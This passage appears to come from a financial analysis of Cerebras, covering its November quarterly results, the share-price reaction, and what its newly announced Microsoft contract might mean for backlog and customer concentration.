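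Investors responded favourably in November. Core revenue for the third quarter was 70 percent higher than a year earlier and well above the $214.7 million that analysts expected. The adjusted operating margin was –14 percent, compared with a forecast of about –24 percent. Wheatley reported that the shares rose by almost 18 percent in late trading. However, after-hours prices are based on few trades and can reverse by the next close.

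### The Microsoft deal

Cerebras announced Microsoft as a customer alongside the November results. It gave few details and did not disclose the contract's value. Feldman said the two companies had signed about a month earlier and that revenue should begin in the first quarter of 2027.

Wheatley took the small rise in the backlog, to $26 billion, as a reason to suspect that Cerebras's recent agreements with AWS, Oracle and Microsoft were all modest. But a backlog measured at the end of September would not include a Microsoft contract signed around mid-October, so it can't be used to judge that contract's size. The August backlog was also an incomplete guide to AWS because, according to Zhitong Finance, it excluded the largest cloud companies. The year-end backlog will be the first that could include Microsoft, provided the contract commits it to buy and runs for more than a year.

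Even a large contract would take time to change each customer's share of Cerebras's business. If Cerebras triples its sales in 2027, Microsoft would have to spend about $270 million that year to reach 10 percent of revenue, more than twice what G42 spent in 2025. To make up a tenth of the backlog, it would have to commit to almost $3 billion. The deal would ease the shortage of buildings if Microsoft installs the machines in its own data centres, where Cerebras can start earning from them sooner. If Microsoft rents capacity in Cerebras's cloud instead, it will compete with OpenAI for the same scarce space. The companies have not published which arrangement the deal uses.
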